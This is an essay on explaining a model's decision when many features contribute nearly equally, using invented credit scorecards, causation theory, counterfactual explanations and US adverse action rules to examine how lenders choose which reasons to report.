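# Explaining a model's decision when many features matter almost equally

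## What it means to explain a decision by naming features

Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help make decisions about individual people. Such a model takes in information about a person and returns a prediction, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. People who get an unfavourable decision usually want to know why, and in some fields the law entitles them to an answer. US lenders must send a refused applicant an adverse action notice, which states the specific reasons for the refusal. The answer is often a few entries from the person's file, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This works well when one entry caused the refusal. But many models add up a large number of entries, none of which stands out, and then it is much less clear what the applicant learns from hearing one of them named.

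Each such entry is a feature, meaning one item of information that a model uses, such as income or length of employment. Credit scoring combines features in one of the simplest ways. As Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, the lender gives each feature a number of points, adds them up, and bases the decision on the total score. The cutoff is the lowest score that brings approval.

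A points table with eight rows can be explained without special tools, but a neural network with several hundred features needs them. Many of these tools produce post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after training without simplifying the model. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), such methods aim to show how a model behaved and why, without revealing its inner workings. One family of these methods, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its share in the model's output. LIME, a widely used example, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around the case being explained. SHAP, another example, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the features that would have altered the decision, such as "with $5,000 more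 in annual income you would have got the loan". A lender can use either kind of output to write a short-list explanation, which names one or a few features and leaves out the rest.

### Causes of the output

Explanations of this sort are full of causal words. The low income "led to" the refusal, or the applicant lost the loan "because of" a short employment record. These words describe causes of the model's output, which need not be causes of the outcome it predicts. Suppose a scorecard gives fewer points to people with old cars because, in past data, such people defaulted more often. An old car can then cause a refusal even if old cars don't make anyone default. US credit rules reflect this distinction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rule on adverse action notices, says that a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual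 reason, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Causal claims in this narrower sense are much easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can change one number in an applicant's file and run the model again, but nobody can observe how the applicant's life would have gone with a newer car. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) treats the trained model itself as the causal system, with the features as possible causes and the prediction as the event to explain. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) derives causes for a classifier's output from the relation between inputs and outputs alone, so the check does not require examining the model's internals.

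Mothilal and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that one can change any feature without changing the others. That is always possible in a computer file but often not in a person's life, since a new job resets length of employment and usually changes income as well.

### Three senses of "important"

"The most important feature" is ambiguous, even to someone who has both the model and the applicant's file. It can mean the feature that contributed most to the score, but contribution has to be measured against a reference point. Six points out of ten may be good or bad, depending on what other applicants get. The CFPB describes two reference points for lenders who use a scoring system. A lender may look for the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The agency accepts both methods, and any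 other that gives substantially similar results.

A second sense, from law and philosophy, is the but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would have been different, all else unchanged. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) gives an example that an applicant might hear: the bank would have accepted the application "had it not been for your low bank balance". Strictly speaking, the cause here is a balance of $2,500. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a variable alone is never a cause, only the variable's taking a specific value. Adverse action notices are looser, since the CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to infer that the period was too short.

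The third sense concerns sufficiency. A feature can matter because its value belongs to a set of feature values that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is a sufficient reason if removing any value from it would mean the decision was no longer fixed.

Even in a tiny model, a feature can explain a decision in one of these senses but not in another. Mothilal and colleagues use a rule with three yes-or-no features, worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.5. A person with all three scores 0.6. Without the first feature the total drops to 0.2 and the decision flips, so the first is a but-for cause. Without the second or the third, the total drops only to 0.5, which still passes. The first feature does not suffice on its own, because 0.4 is below the cutoff, but it suffices together with either of the others. So the second feature adds 0.1 to the total and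 belongs to a sufficient reason, but removing it alone does not change the decision.

Mothilal and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to rank the features in three public datasets on income and credit, then searched for changes that would reverse each decision. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let only that feature vary; to test whether it was sufficient, they held it fixed and let all the others vary. The top-ranked features often failed both tests. On two of the datasets, the search found more reversals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This is partly because there are more features outside the top three than in it. LIME and SHAP also aren't designed to find but-for causes. Still, a reader who takes "most important" to mean "you were denied the loan because of this" would often be wrong.

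### Two refused applicants

An invented scorecard shows the difficulty precisely. It has eight features, like one that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor imagined in 1980, but the numbers here are new. The lender gives each feature a whole number of points from 0 to 10, adds them up, and approves anyone with 50 or more. The lender refuses both of the following people.

| | Features 1 to 7 | Feature 8 | Total | Points short |
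|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 6 each | 7 | 49 | 1 |
| Applicant B | 5 each | 5 | 40 | 10 |

One more point on any feature, even the eighth, on which Applicant A did best, would have raised A's total to 50 and led to approval. By the but-for test, all eight features are therefore causes of the refusal. Applicant B's refusal has no but-for cause among the eight features, because raising any one of them from 5 to the maximum of 10 would have brought the total only to 45, and the lender would still have refused.

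So a lender who tests one feature at a time has eight reasons to give the applicant who nearly passed but none to give B, who missed by ten points, even though B's file is weaker on every line.

Comparison with a reference point does not pick out one feature either. Suppose that people who only just pass average 6.25 points on each feature, for a total of 50. Applicant A is then 0.25 points below average on seven features and 0.75 points above it on feature 8, which counts in A's favour by this measure even though it is still a but-for cause. Applicant B is 1.25 points below average on all eight. The CFPB also allows comparison with the average for all applicants. If that average is 5 points per feature, A is above average on every feature and B is exactly average on every feature, so neither has a feature below average. Real averages would differ from feature to feature and would usually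 break these ties, but the result would then depend on other people's scores.

Both refusals are near-ties, meaning that several features matter equally, or almost equally, to one decision. They are different kinds of near-tie, but the but-for test separates them unhelpfully, because it marks every feature in one file and none in the other.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation have long known the pattern in Applicant B's file. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. In one version, the fire needs both the match and the lightning, so each is a but-for cause, meaning that the forest would not have burned without it. In the other version, either would have been enough to burn the forest, so neither is a but-for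 cause, although it would be absurd to conclude that the fire had no cause.

The second version is a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more causes than it needs, so that removing one does not change it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports a common way to define this precisely, as two or more distinct sets of causes that are each sufficient for the outcome. Any seven of Applicant B's features are sufficient for the refusal, because they hold 35 points and the eighth can add at most 10. Six are not, because they hold 30 points and two tens would bring the total to 50. B's refusal therefore has eight such sets, or sufficient reasons, each with seven features. Applicant A's refusal has only one, which contains all eight features, because a ten in place of any one score would raise the total to 52 or 53.

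The counts explain the odd results of the but-for test. A feature is a but-for cause exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. If some sufficient reason omits the feature, changing it leaves the decision the same. If every sufficient reason includes it, the other features cannot guarantee the decision, so some change to this one will reverse it. A has only one sufficient reason, which contains all of its features, so each of them is a but-for cause. B has eight, and each of its features is missing from one of them, so none is a but-for cause.

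Definitions of causation differ on whether a single factor counts as a cause in an overdetermined case. The original definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl allows one to imagine the lightning away and then test the match, so the match and the lightning are each a cause. Halpern's modified definition forbids changing the other facts in this way, so the two together are the cause and each is only a part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right and settles for showing that a definition is useful. The choice of definition affects what an adverse action notice could say. The original would allow "your income was a cause of the refusal", while the modified version would allow only "your income was part of a cause".

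Features can fail the but-for test without being tied. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. With good credit she would still have been refused, because the bank never checks a woman's credit. As a man she would also have been refused, because she would have failed the credit check. Neither feature passes the but-for test, yet her gender plainly caused the refusal, since the credit check never took place. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup cause from operating. Detecting it requires following the steps by which the bank reached its decision. Applicant B's case has no such steps, because all eight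 numbers enter the sum together and no feature keeps another from counting.

Testing several features at once does find but-for causes of B's refusal. Raising any two features to 10 brings the total to exactly 50, so each pair is jointly a but-for cause, which Woydt and colleagues define as a smallest combination whose change reverses the outcome. They also object that counterfactual explanations rest on but-for reasoning and so miss overdetermination. In B's case, the problem is that there are too many correct explanations. "You would have got the loan with top marks for income and length of employment" is a correct counterfactual explanation of the refusal, and so are the corresponding sentences about the other 27 pairs. Two more points on each of any five features would also have reversed the decision.

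## The objection that a short list is an arbitrary choice among equal reasons

A lender who sends Applicant B only one of the 28 correct two-feature explanations makes a choice that B cannot see. Critics of short-list explanations have objected to that choice since the first years of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), the US law that introduced the adverse action notice.

### Two scorecards from 1980

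The regulation that implements ECOA requires a notice to be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. According to a 1976 Senate report, refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, tested that expectation against two example scorecards, both of which Selbst and Barocas recount. One, an imaginary scorecard, adds up points for eight features, including whether the applicant owns or rents a home, whether they have a home telephone, and their type of occupation. An applicant who falls one point short could have all eight listed as principal reasons.

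A better value on any of eight features would have changed the outcome for Applicant A, so Selbst and Barocas grant that a list of all eight is correct in one sense. But a lender who names only some of them is choosing arbitrarily among equally valid reasons, and they think this conflicts with the duty to give specific notice that an applicant can act on.

Taylor's other scorecard, which was real, gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for stays of six months to one year five months, and 27 for stays of one and a half years to three years five months. Applicants could not score 39 again until they had lived at the same address for seven and a half years.

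Suppose this lender refuses someone who has lived in the same place for a year, and gives "length of residence" as the reason. The applicant will probably conclude that the stay was too short and wait. Six months later, the score for residence has fallen by three points, whereas moving house would have raised it by nine. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the same problem in a hypothetical newer model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. "Length of employment" would not tell a refused applicant whether the period was too short or too long.

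The two scorecards are hard to explain briefly for different reasons. The imaginary one has a simple rule but too many equally good reasons, while the real one has a feature whose rule is too odd to fit into three words. A lender who explained the residence rule briefly would leave most of it out, and Selbst and Barocas expect the complete rule to overwhelm the applicant.

Courts have not always required lenders to give very specific reasons. In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc* (1986), a federal court considered a credit refusal whose first stated reason was "credit bureau report/delinquent history". The court called it a close question whether the reasons were specific enough. It accepted them out of deference to the Federal Reserve's regulations, and added that without those regulations it would probably have found a violation.

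### From eight features to several hundred

Selbst and Barocas apply Taylor's imaginary example to machine learning. They begin with post hoc tools that vary one feature, hold the others constant, and record how the output changes. The result seems to be just what a lender needs for an adverse action notice.

Explaining a decision becomes harder when a model uses many more features and each contributes only a little. A list of every feature with some influence would be too long to help the applicant understand the decision, but if the lender shortens it, the cut is arbitrary. Selbst and Barocas find this unsatisfying "when all features are equivalently, or nearly equivalently, important".

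They then use this to object to the whole approach. A lender whose simple model predicts well can read the reasons directly from the model and has little use for a post hoc tool. The tools appeal most to a lender who can reach the desired accuracy only by vastly expanding the range of features. That lender's decisions are also the most likely to rest on many small contributions, so the tools would work worst there.

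Credit was a doubtful example in 2018, when Selbst and Barocas noted that credit models seemed fairly simple, probably because of the disclosure laws, and that lenders had for decades used small sets of features, perhaps making their models less accurate. That description is now dated, since Hiller and Jones (2022) report in *Who's Keeping Score?* that newer credit rating products use social media activity, college grades and even the time of day a person applies. Knight (2024) cites research suggesting that a wider range of factors can bring affordable credit to people without a credit history, but finds such models hard to reconcile with the duty to state specific reasons.

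Selbst and Barocas also worry that people tend to treat the reasons for one decision as a general rule. Suppose the lender tells Applicant A that the reasons were income and length of employment, on each of which A scored 6. A might then expect the lender to refuse a neighbour with the same income and length of employment. But if the neighbour scores 7 on the other six features, the total is 54 and the lender approves. People can make this mistake even without a tie, because a feature that settles one case may not settle the next. A near-tie makes it worse, since the listed features contributed no more to A's own result than the unlisted ones.

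Letting people experiment with the model does not remove the problem. Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, offers a simulator that shows how a step such as opening a new credit card would affect the user's credit score. Selbst and Barocas think such tools can give people a useful feel for a simple model. But if the model is complex, they expect users to settle on the simplest rule that fits the few changes they happened to try, and so to give a handful of variables "unique significance".

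The eight-feature scorecard shows that this can happen even with a simple model, at least if the simulator reports only approval or refusal. If Applicant A tries a higher income first, the refusal changes to an approval, and A may well stop there and conclude that income was the reason. If A had started with length of employment, that would have seemed to be the reason instead. Applicant B can raise any single feature to its maximum without changing the result, and might conclude that nothing in the file matters.

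### Inscrutable or nonintuitive

Selbst and Barocas argue that calls for explanation treat two separate problems, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, as one. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them even with full access. The test is whether a person can work out in their head the model's output for a given input.

That is easier when the output changes at a steady rate as a feature changes, always moves in the same direction, and makes no sudden jumps, and when the model has few features. Taylor's real scorecard lacks the first three properties for residence alone. A model with several hundred features lacks the fourth, even if every feature has the first three.

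A nonintuitive model may be easy to follow, but nobody can sensibly explain why its rules hold. Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern is easy to state, but it is hard to say why it exists or whether an employer should rely on it.

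Near-ties belong with inscrutability, if they belong with either. They raise the question of what the model did with a particular file, which would remain even if every feature were as sensible as income. But they fit only loosely, because a tie can arise in a model that is easy to understand. Taylor's imaginary scorecard has all four of the helpful properties, and anyone who can add can work out its result, yet it produces a perfect tie. A decision becomes inscrutable when there are too many equal reasons to read. A lender could print eight features with their points on a single page, but a page with five hundred would help very few applicants.

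Selbst and Barocas draw another distinction that fits the problem better, between outcome-based explanations, which state the facts that proved relevant to one decision, and logic-based explanations, which describe the rules. A near-tie is a problem for outcome-based explanations because only they require someone to choose which facts to mention. This is partly why Selbst and Barocas look for a remedy in describing the rules.

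It still matters whether features are intuitive, because when several matter almost equally, a lender can leave the strange ones out of its notices without writing anything false. Suppose that income, choice of browser and hour of application each lower an applicant's score by the same number of points. A lender who names only income gives a true reason that sounds right, but the applicant never learns about the two features that most people would want to challenge.

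### Whose scale, and whose choice

The ties discussed so far have been ties in points, the unit in which a scorecard measures every feature. Most models have no such common unit. Barocas and colleagues examine principal reasons and counterfactual explanations together because both highlight some features and withhold the rest. Both methods also require measuring how far the applicant is from a reference point, such as the average or the cutoff, which takes a common scale for dollars of income and years of employment.

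Explanation methods usually derive the scale for comparing features from how widely each one varies in the training data, the past cases the model learned from. Barocas and colleagues point out that this makes the exchange rate between features somewhat arbitrary. A year in the job might count as much as $5,000 of annual income under one lender's data and $10,000 under a competitor's.

The exchange rate can determine whether two features tie. Suppose Applicant A could earn the missing point with either $5,000 more in income or one more year in the job. On the first lender's scale, these changes are equally large, so the features tie. On the second lender's scale, $5,000 counts as only half a year, so a method that selects the smallest change will select income, even though A and the scorecard are the same in both cases.

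Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it requires of the applicant. That would give the lender a good reason to choose one feature over another in many ties. For example, an applicant who is due a pay rise next month would clearly benefit from hearing about income. But the difficulty of a change differs from person to person, and the lender usually doesn't know it. To find out, the lender would have to collect details about health, family and future plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a privacy disaster.

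The easiest change for an applicant to make is not obviously the right one to report. It suits a counterfactual explanation, which is meant to help the applicant succeed next time. But if the explanation is meant to tell applicants what the lender held against them, the features they cannot change may be the most important to name. Barocas and colleagues fear that a counterfactual explanation could persuade people that they had control over a refusal that actually depended on a trait such as race.

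US law leaves most of these questions to the lender. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders "a remarkable degree of power" in a procedure meant to give some power back to applicants. In their example, a counterfactual explanation must describe what would earn a loan at a particular interest rate, and the lender may choose the rate that seems best for the applicant or the one that brings in the most profit. They offer no evidence that lenders choose the most profitable rate, but argue that little would stop them from doing so.

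Near-ties give a lender more power to choose which reasons it discloses. If one feature clearly dominates a decision and the lender names a different one as the main reason, its statement is false, and a regulator with access to the model could show that. When eight features matter equally, the lender can name whichever it likes and still tell the truth about each.

### How much of the objection needs an exact tie

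A defender of short lists could reply that real models rarely give eight features exactly the same weight. If one feature counts even slightly more than the others, a lender with a fixed ranking rule has a reason to put it first, so the choice is not, strictly speaking, arbitrary.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the order of nearly tied features can depend on the ranking rule. The CFPB accepts comparing an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. If the difference between the two groups' averages varies slightly from feature to feature, the two comparisons can rank nearly tied features differently.

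| Points per feature | Features 1 to 4 | Features 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant B | 5 | 5 |
| Average of people who only just passed | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of all applicants | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Compared with people who only just passed, Applicant B falls furthest short on features 1 to 4, by 1.3 points each against 1.2 on the others. Compared with all applicants, B falls furthest short on features 5 to 8, by 0.6 points against 0.5. A lender who reports the four largest shortfalls would therefore send B one of two lists with no feature in common, depending on which comparison the lender used. The agency describes both methods, and the arbitrary choice is now between them rather than between features. A lender who commits to one method in advance can't pick reasons to suit each case, which removes some of the power that worries Barocas and colleagues, but B's four reasons would still depend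 more on the method than on B's file.

The complaint that a short list leaves out too much applies whenever no small group of features accounts for most of the result, even if no features are tied. In the table, features 1 to 4 make up 5.2 of the 10 points by which B falls below people who only just passed, so a notice that names only those four covers about half of the shortfall. If 500 features contributed equally to the shortfall, four of them would cover less than one percent of it.

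The claim that post hoc tools fail where they are most attractive is less well supported. Selbst and Barocas say only that the tools "may not work well" for such models. The claim assumes that a model with very many features will base each decision on very many of them, which need not be true. Few applicants have been through a bankruptcy, for example, but it may decide the outcome for those who have. A model could get much of its accuracy from hundreds of such rare facts, each decisive for a handful of people, and a one-line explanation would then be enough for nearly everyone. The number of features in a model is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to explain one refusal. Finding the latter would require examining a lender's actual refusals and counting the features behind each, which neither of the two articles attempts.

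### Whether an arbitrary list is a misleading one

If a lender chose four of Applicant A's eight features at random, each of the four would still be a but-for cause of the refusal, so every statement in the notice would be true even though the selection was arbitrary.

The list may mislead A by omitting the other four. People who read a list of "principal reasons" will naturally assume that anything missing mattered less, and the US rules encourage that assumption by forbidding a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Official guidance also discourages lists of more than four, so in a large tie the lender cannot easily follow both the rules and the guidance.

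A would not make this mistake if the notice included a sentence saying that these were four of eight equally important reasons, though the selection would be just as arbitrary. A selection can also mislead without being arbitrary. A lender that always compares applicants with people who only just passed is not choosing arbitrarily when it sends B features 1 to 4, but B is unlikely to guess that each is only a tenth of a point ahead of the other four.

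To conclude that an arbitrary short list is misleading, one must also assume that readers take a feature's omission as evidence that it mattered less. This is plausible, but it is a claim about people, and arguments about models cannot establish it. Barocas and colleagues themselves call for research into what people do when they receive such explanations.

A list can be true and not misleading but still be of little use. Taylor's example of an applicant who misses by one point makes this problem look small, because Applicant A can succeed by improving whichever feature the lender names, provided that A can change that feature and the others stay as they are. The arbitrary choice does much more harm to applicants further below the cutoff. Applicant B needs ten more points and cannot get them from any one feature. Even if the lender named four features, B would have to gain an average of 2.5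 points on each, and a notice that lists only reasons does not give these amounts.

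## The case for giving only a few reasons

A defender of short lists can grant that a notice naming four of Applicant A's eight features omits four equally real causes. They can reply that every causal explanation omits some causes, even one that people find perfectly satisfactory. If so, omitting causes is not a fault in itself, and critics and defenders should be arguing about how to choose which causes to name.

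### Every explanation leaves causes out

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the real cause of an event is all of its conditions together. When a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say that he died because he ate it, but the dish would not have killed him without a particular constitution and state of health. Mill complained of the "capricious manner" in which people pick one condition and call it the cause. Selbst and Barocas make much the same objection to short lists of reasons for a scorecard's decision.

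A strict demand for complete explanations would rule out long lists too. Applicant A's refusal depended on the lender's cutoff as well as on A's file, since a lender with a cutoff of 49 would have approved A. It also depended on the table that converts income into points, and on A having applied. A notice that lists all eight features mentions none of these. Anyone who thinks that notice is complete enough must have some principle for what a lender may omit, and that principle might also justify listing fewer features.

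The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed such principles in *Causation in the Law* (1959). People single out what is abnormal, or what somebody deliberately did, and treat the rest as background. They say a dropped match caused a forest fire, and don't mention the oxygen because every forest has it. What counts as abnormal can vary with the speaker. In one of their examples, a woman whose husband has a stomach ulcer says that parsnips gave him indigestion, because he has the ulcer every day and eats parsnips only sometimes. His doctor blames the ulcer, because other people eat parsnips without trouble.

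Germund Hesslow argues in "The Problem of Causal Selection" (1988) that an explanation accounts for a difference between one case and some others, so the cause to name is one that the other cases lack. If someone compares a burning forest with the same forest a day earlier, the dropped match makes the difference. If they compare it with a wet forest where someone also dropped a match, the dryness does. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Hesslow also held that an informative explanation must add to what the listener already believes.

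In "Causation" (1973), David Lewis called rules for selecting among causes principles of "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss them, because the causes they pass over are still causes. Lewis's later essay "Causal Explanation" (1986) nevertheless supports giving only a few reasons. It holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that which information is useful depends on what the questioner wants to know. For example, if someone asks why Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, the answer is that a university in Melbourne sent an invitation, which would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. That answer leaves out nearly everything that led to the trip, but nobody would call it false or capricious. In the same way, a lender who names two causes of a refusal gives true information about its causal history and need not claim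 that the other causes were smaller.

### What people do when they explain

Psychologists have found that people select causes in roughly these ways. Tim Miller reviewed their work, along with work in philosophy and cognitive science, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Mittelstadt and colleagues summarise an earlier version of his review. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. They are more likely to ask when an event seems abnormal to them. They rarely expect the complete cause, and the people who answer are good at picking one or two causes from a very large number. In experiments, people prefer explanations that draw a contrast even when the full causal chain would not be hard to follow, so the preference isn't only a way of saving effort.

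This evidence makes an explanation with three or four entries seem normal and a page of five hundred seem strange. But it shows what people do and like, which may not be what informs them best. Experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people preferred an explanation with one cause to an explanation with two, even when the two-cause explanation was more probable. Some of the appeal of short lists may come from the same bias.

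Miller's third finding, that explanation is social, also weakens the comparison with everyday life. A person who gets too short an answer from a friend can ask another question. "Because of the traffic" is an acceptable reason for being late partly because the listener can reply that there is always traffic. A lender usually explains nothing further after sending an adverse action notice. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that explanations must be selective, and conclude that developers should treat explaining a model as an exchange in which the recipient's interests and expectations help to decide what is relevant. They observe that AI tools usually select reasons by statistical weight alone. In a near-tie, the weights are too similar to separate the features.

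### Breaking a tie or moving it

Abnormality can break some ties between features. Suppose a recent bankruptcy and a middling score that most applicants share each take ten points off an applicant's total. By Hart and Honoré's principle, the explanation should cite the bankruptcy, and few people would disagree. But Applicant A has seven scores of 6 and one of 7, none of which is unusual in itself. A score of 6 can be unusual only compared with other people's scores, so someone must first decide which people to include in the comparison.

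Comparing A with a specific person can single out one feature even when all the features matter equally. Suppose A's neighbour has the same scores except for a 7 on income, which brings the total to 50, and the lender approves the neighbour. If A asks why the lender treated them differently, the only correct answer is income. If A instead asks about a cousin who was approved with the same scores as A except for a 7 on length of employment, the only correct answer is length of employment. A's choice of comparison determines the answer, but a lender sending out a notice doesn't know about the neighbour or the cousin. The lender can only explain why A was refused rather than approved, and each of the eight features explains that equally well.

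When features matter almost equally, the choice of which to cite therefore depends on the comparison, and whoever supplies the comparison makes that choice. Lewis's criterion, the questioner's interest, leaves a similar choice to the lender, who would have to guess that interest.

Choosing a comparison is still easier to defend than choosing a subset of features directly. There are far fewer sensible comparisons than subsets, a lender can describe one in a sentence, and people can argue about which is better. It is much easier to argue that a refused applicant should hear how they differed from approved applicants than to argue that income deserves mention ahead of length of employment when both scored 6.

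### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a selection rule that avoids ranking causes altogether. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), they suggest telling people the smallest change that would have given them a different decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues, the same three researchers, describe the method as a search. Write x for the applicant's file, c for an altered file, f(c) for the model's output on the altered file and T for the output the applicant wanted. The search looks for the c that minimises

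λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where d measures how far the altered file is from the real one, and λ is a weight that the method pushes upward until the altered file reaches the target.

For Applicant A, let f be the total score, T the cutoff of 50, and d the number of points changed. Leaving the file alone misses the cutoff by one point, which gives a loss of λ. Adding a point for income reaches the cutoff and gives a loss of 1, for the change itself. The search therefore changes nothing when λ is below 1 and adds the point when λ is above 1. It stops there because a second extra point would only increase the loss.

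The answer "With one more point for income you would have got the loan" has advantages over a list of principal reasons. It gives an amount, which "length of employment" does not. It is exact, whereas a method such as LIME gives only an approximation. It is also true of A without suggesting that income mattered more than anything else, as a heading like "principal reasons" does. The worry that an arbitrary list misleads by omission is therefore weaker here.

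Applicant A has eight smallest changes of one point each, all tied under the formula. Applicant B, who needs ten points, has far more. Counting only whole points and allowing no feature to go above 10, there are 16,808 ways to spread ten points over B's eight features, all with a distance of ten.

Wachter and her colleagues favour a distance that adds up the separate changes, each scaled by how widely the feature varies in the data, partly because it tends to leave most features alone. If the lender also asks for the fewest changed features, B's 16,808 options shrink to the 28 pairs in which both features go up to 10. Ordinary straight-line distance squares each change before adding, so large changes count much more. B then reaches the nearest approved file by gaining one point on six features and two points on the other two, and there are again 28 ways to choose those two. The definition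 of "smallest" therefore determines whether B gets a list of two large changes or eight small ones.

Wachter and her colleagues anticipated some of this and suggested offering several different counterfactuals when one is not enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues caution that even an exact counterfactual is of little use if it has nothing to do with what the applicant wants to know. They also warn that a lender who wants to avoid questions can pick the explanation least likely to provoke them.

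### Four reasons in US credit law

US credit law is the oldest large-scale use of short-list explanations, and its rules partly address the critics' objections. The rules are set out in Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and in the CFPB's official commentary on it. In the commentary, the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but it forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. Because only the second point is binding, a lender with eight principal reasons may list all eight.

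The rules give lenders much less choice of reasons when one feature decided the case. If a lender refuses automatically because of a bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy. If it scores applications first and then has an employee review them, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the employee rejects an applicant with a borderline score, the reasons must come from both stages, and the CFPB again advises giving no more than four in total. A lender that worked like the Old Boys' Club Bank would have to tell Alice that the reason was her gender, and it could not cite a credit score that it never looked at. Lenders can therefore choose among reasons mainly when many features are added into a single score.

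The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires a lender that relies on a credit score from a credit report to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of these factors, which requires listing them in order of their effect on the score, but exactly tied features have no such order. The limit of four also applies to employers, landlords and insurers who use credit reports. A lender that discloses these factors must still explain the refusal itself, so an applicant can receive two short lists about one decision.

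### Two approved methods, two lists

The CFPB's two approved methods for scoring systems both report the features on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the cutoff (the commentary doesn't define "slightly"), and the second uses the average of all applicants.

Suppose A's lender has the averages in the table. Most of its applicants pass comfortably, so the average total is higher for all applicants than for those who barely passed. A minus sign means A did better than the group.

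| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 49 |
| Barely approved applicants | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 52 |
| A's shortfall | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 3 |
| All applicants | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 54 |
| A's shortfall | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5 |

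If the notice gives four reasons, the first method selects features 1 to 4 and the second selects features 5 to 8. As with Applicant B, the two lists share no features.

A tenth of a point decided B's lists, but neither of A's lists was close. Under the first method, the fourth reason has a shortfall of 0.9 and the next feature only 0.1. Under the second, the shortfalls are 1.0 and 0.2. A compliance officer who ran only one of the methods would see four clear reasons and no sign of a tie. The strangest result is for feature 8, A's best score. The first method counts it as A's greatest strength, at 1.2 points above people who got the loan, while the second lists it among the reasons for refusal.

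A defender can reply that the two methods answer different questions and that A is asking the first. This is a better reply than saying that both notices are true. The people who barely passed scored about the same as A on features 5 to 7 and much lower on feature 8. A fell below the average for all applicants on those four features, but so did these people, and the lender approved them, so A's low scores there do little to explain why A failed. This gives a reason for preferring one comparison that doesn't depend on A's file, which is the kind of reason that theories of causal selection lead one to look for.

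The CFPB has not taken that step, so both methods remain approved. If "principal" means "ranked high by whichever approved method the lender uses", then each notice is complete by definition, and the ban on leaving out a principal reason does little more than hold lenders to their chosen method. If principal reasons exist independently of the method, at least one approved method can miss four of them. A lender could avoid the problem by naming every feature that either method selects, but for A that would mean naming all eight.

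### The rules at the end of 2026

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars, or policy statements, about notices based on complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms that prevent a lender from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency said lenders may not use such algorithms.

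Circular 2023-03 covers the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. A lender cannot tick the nearest entry if the model used something else. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shop also could not simply write "purchasing history". The circular calls for more detail about each reason, but it does not call for more reasons or provide a way to choose among equally important ones.

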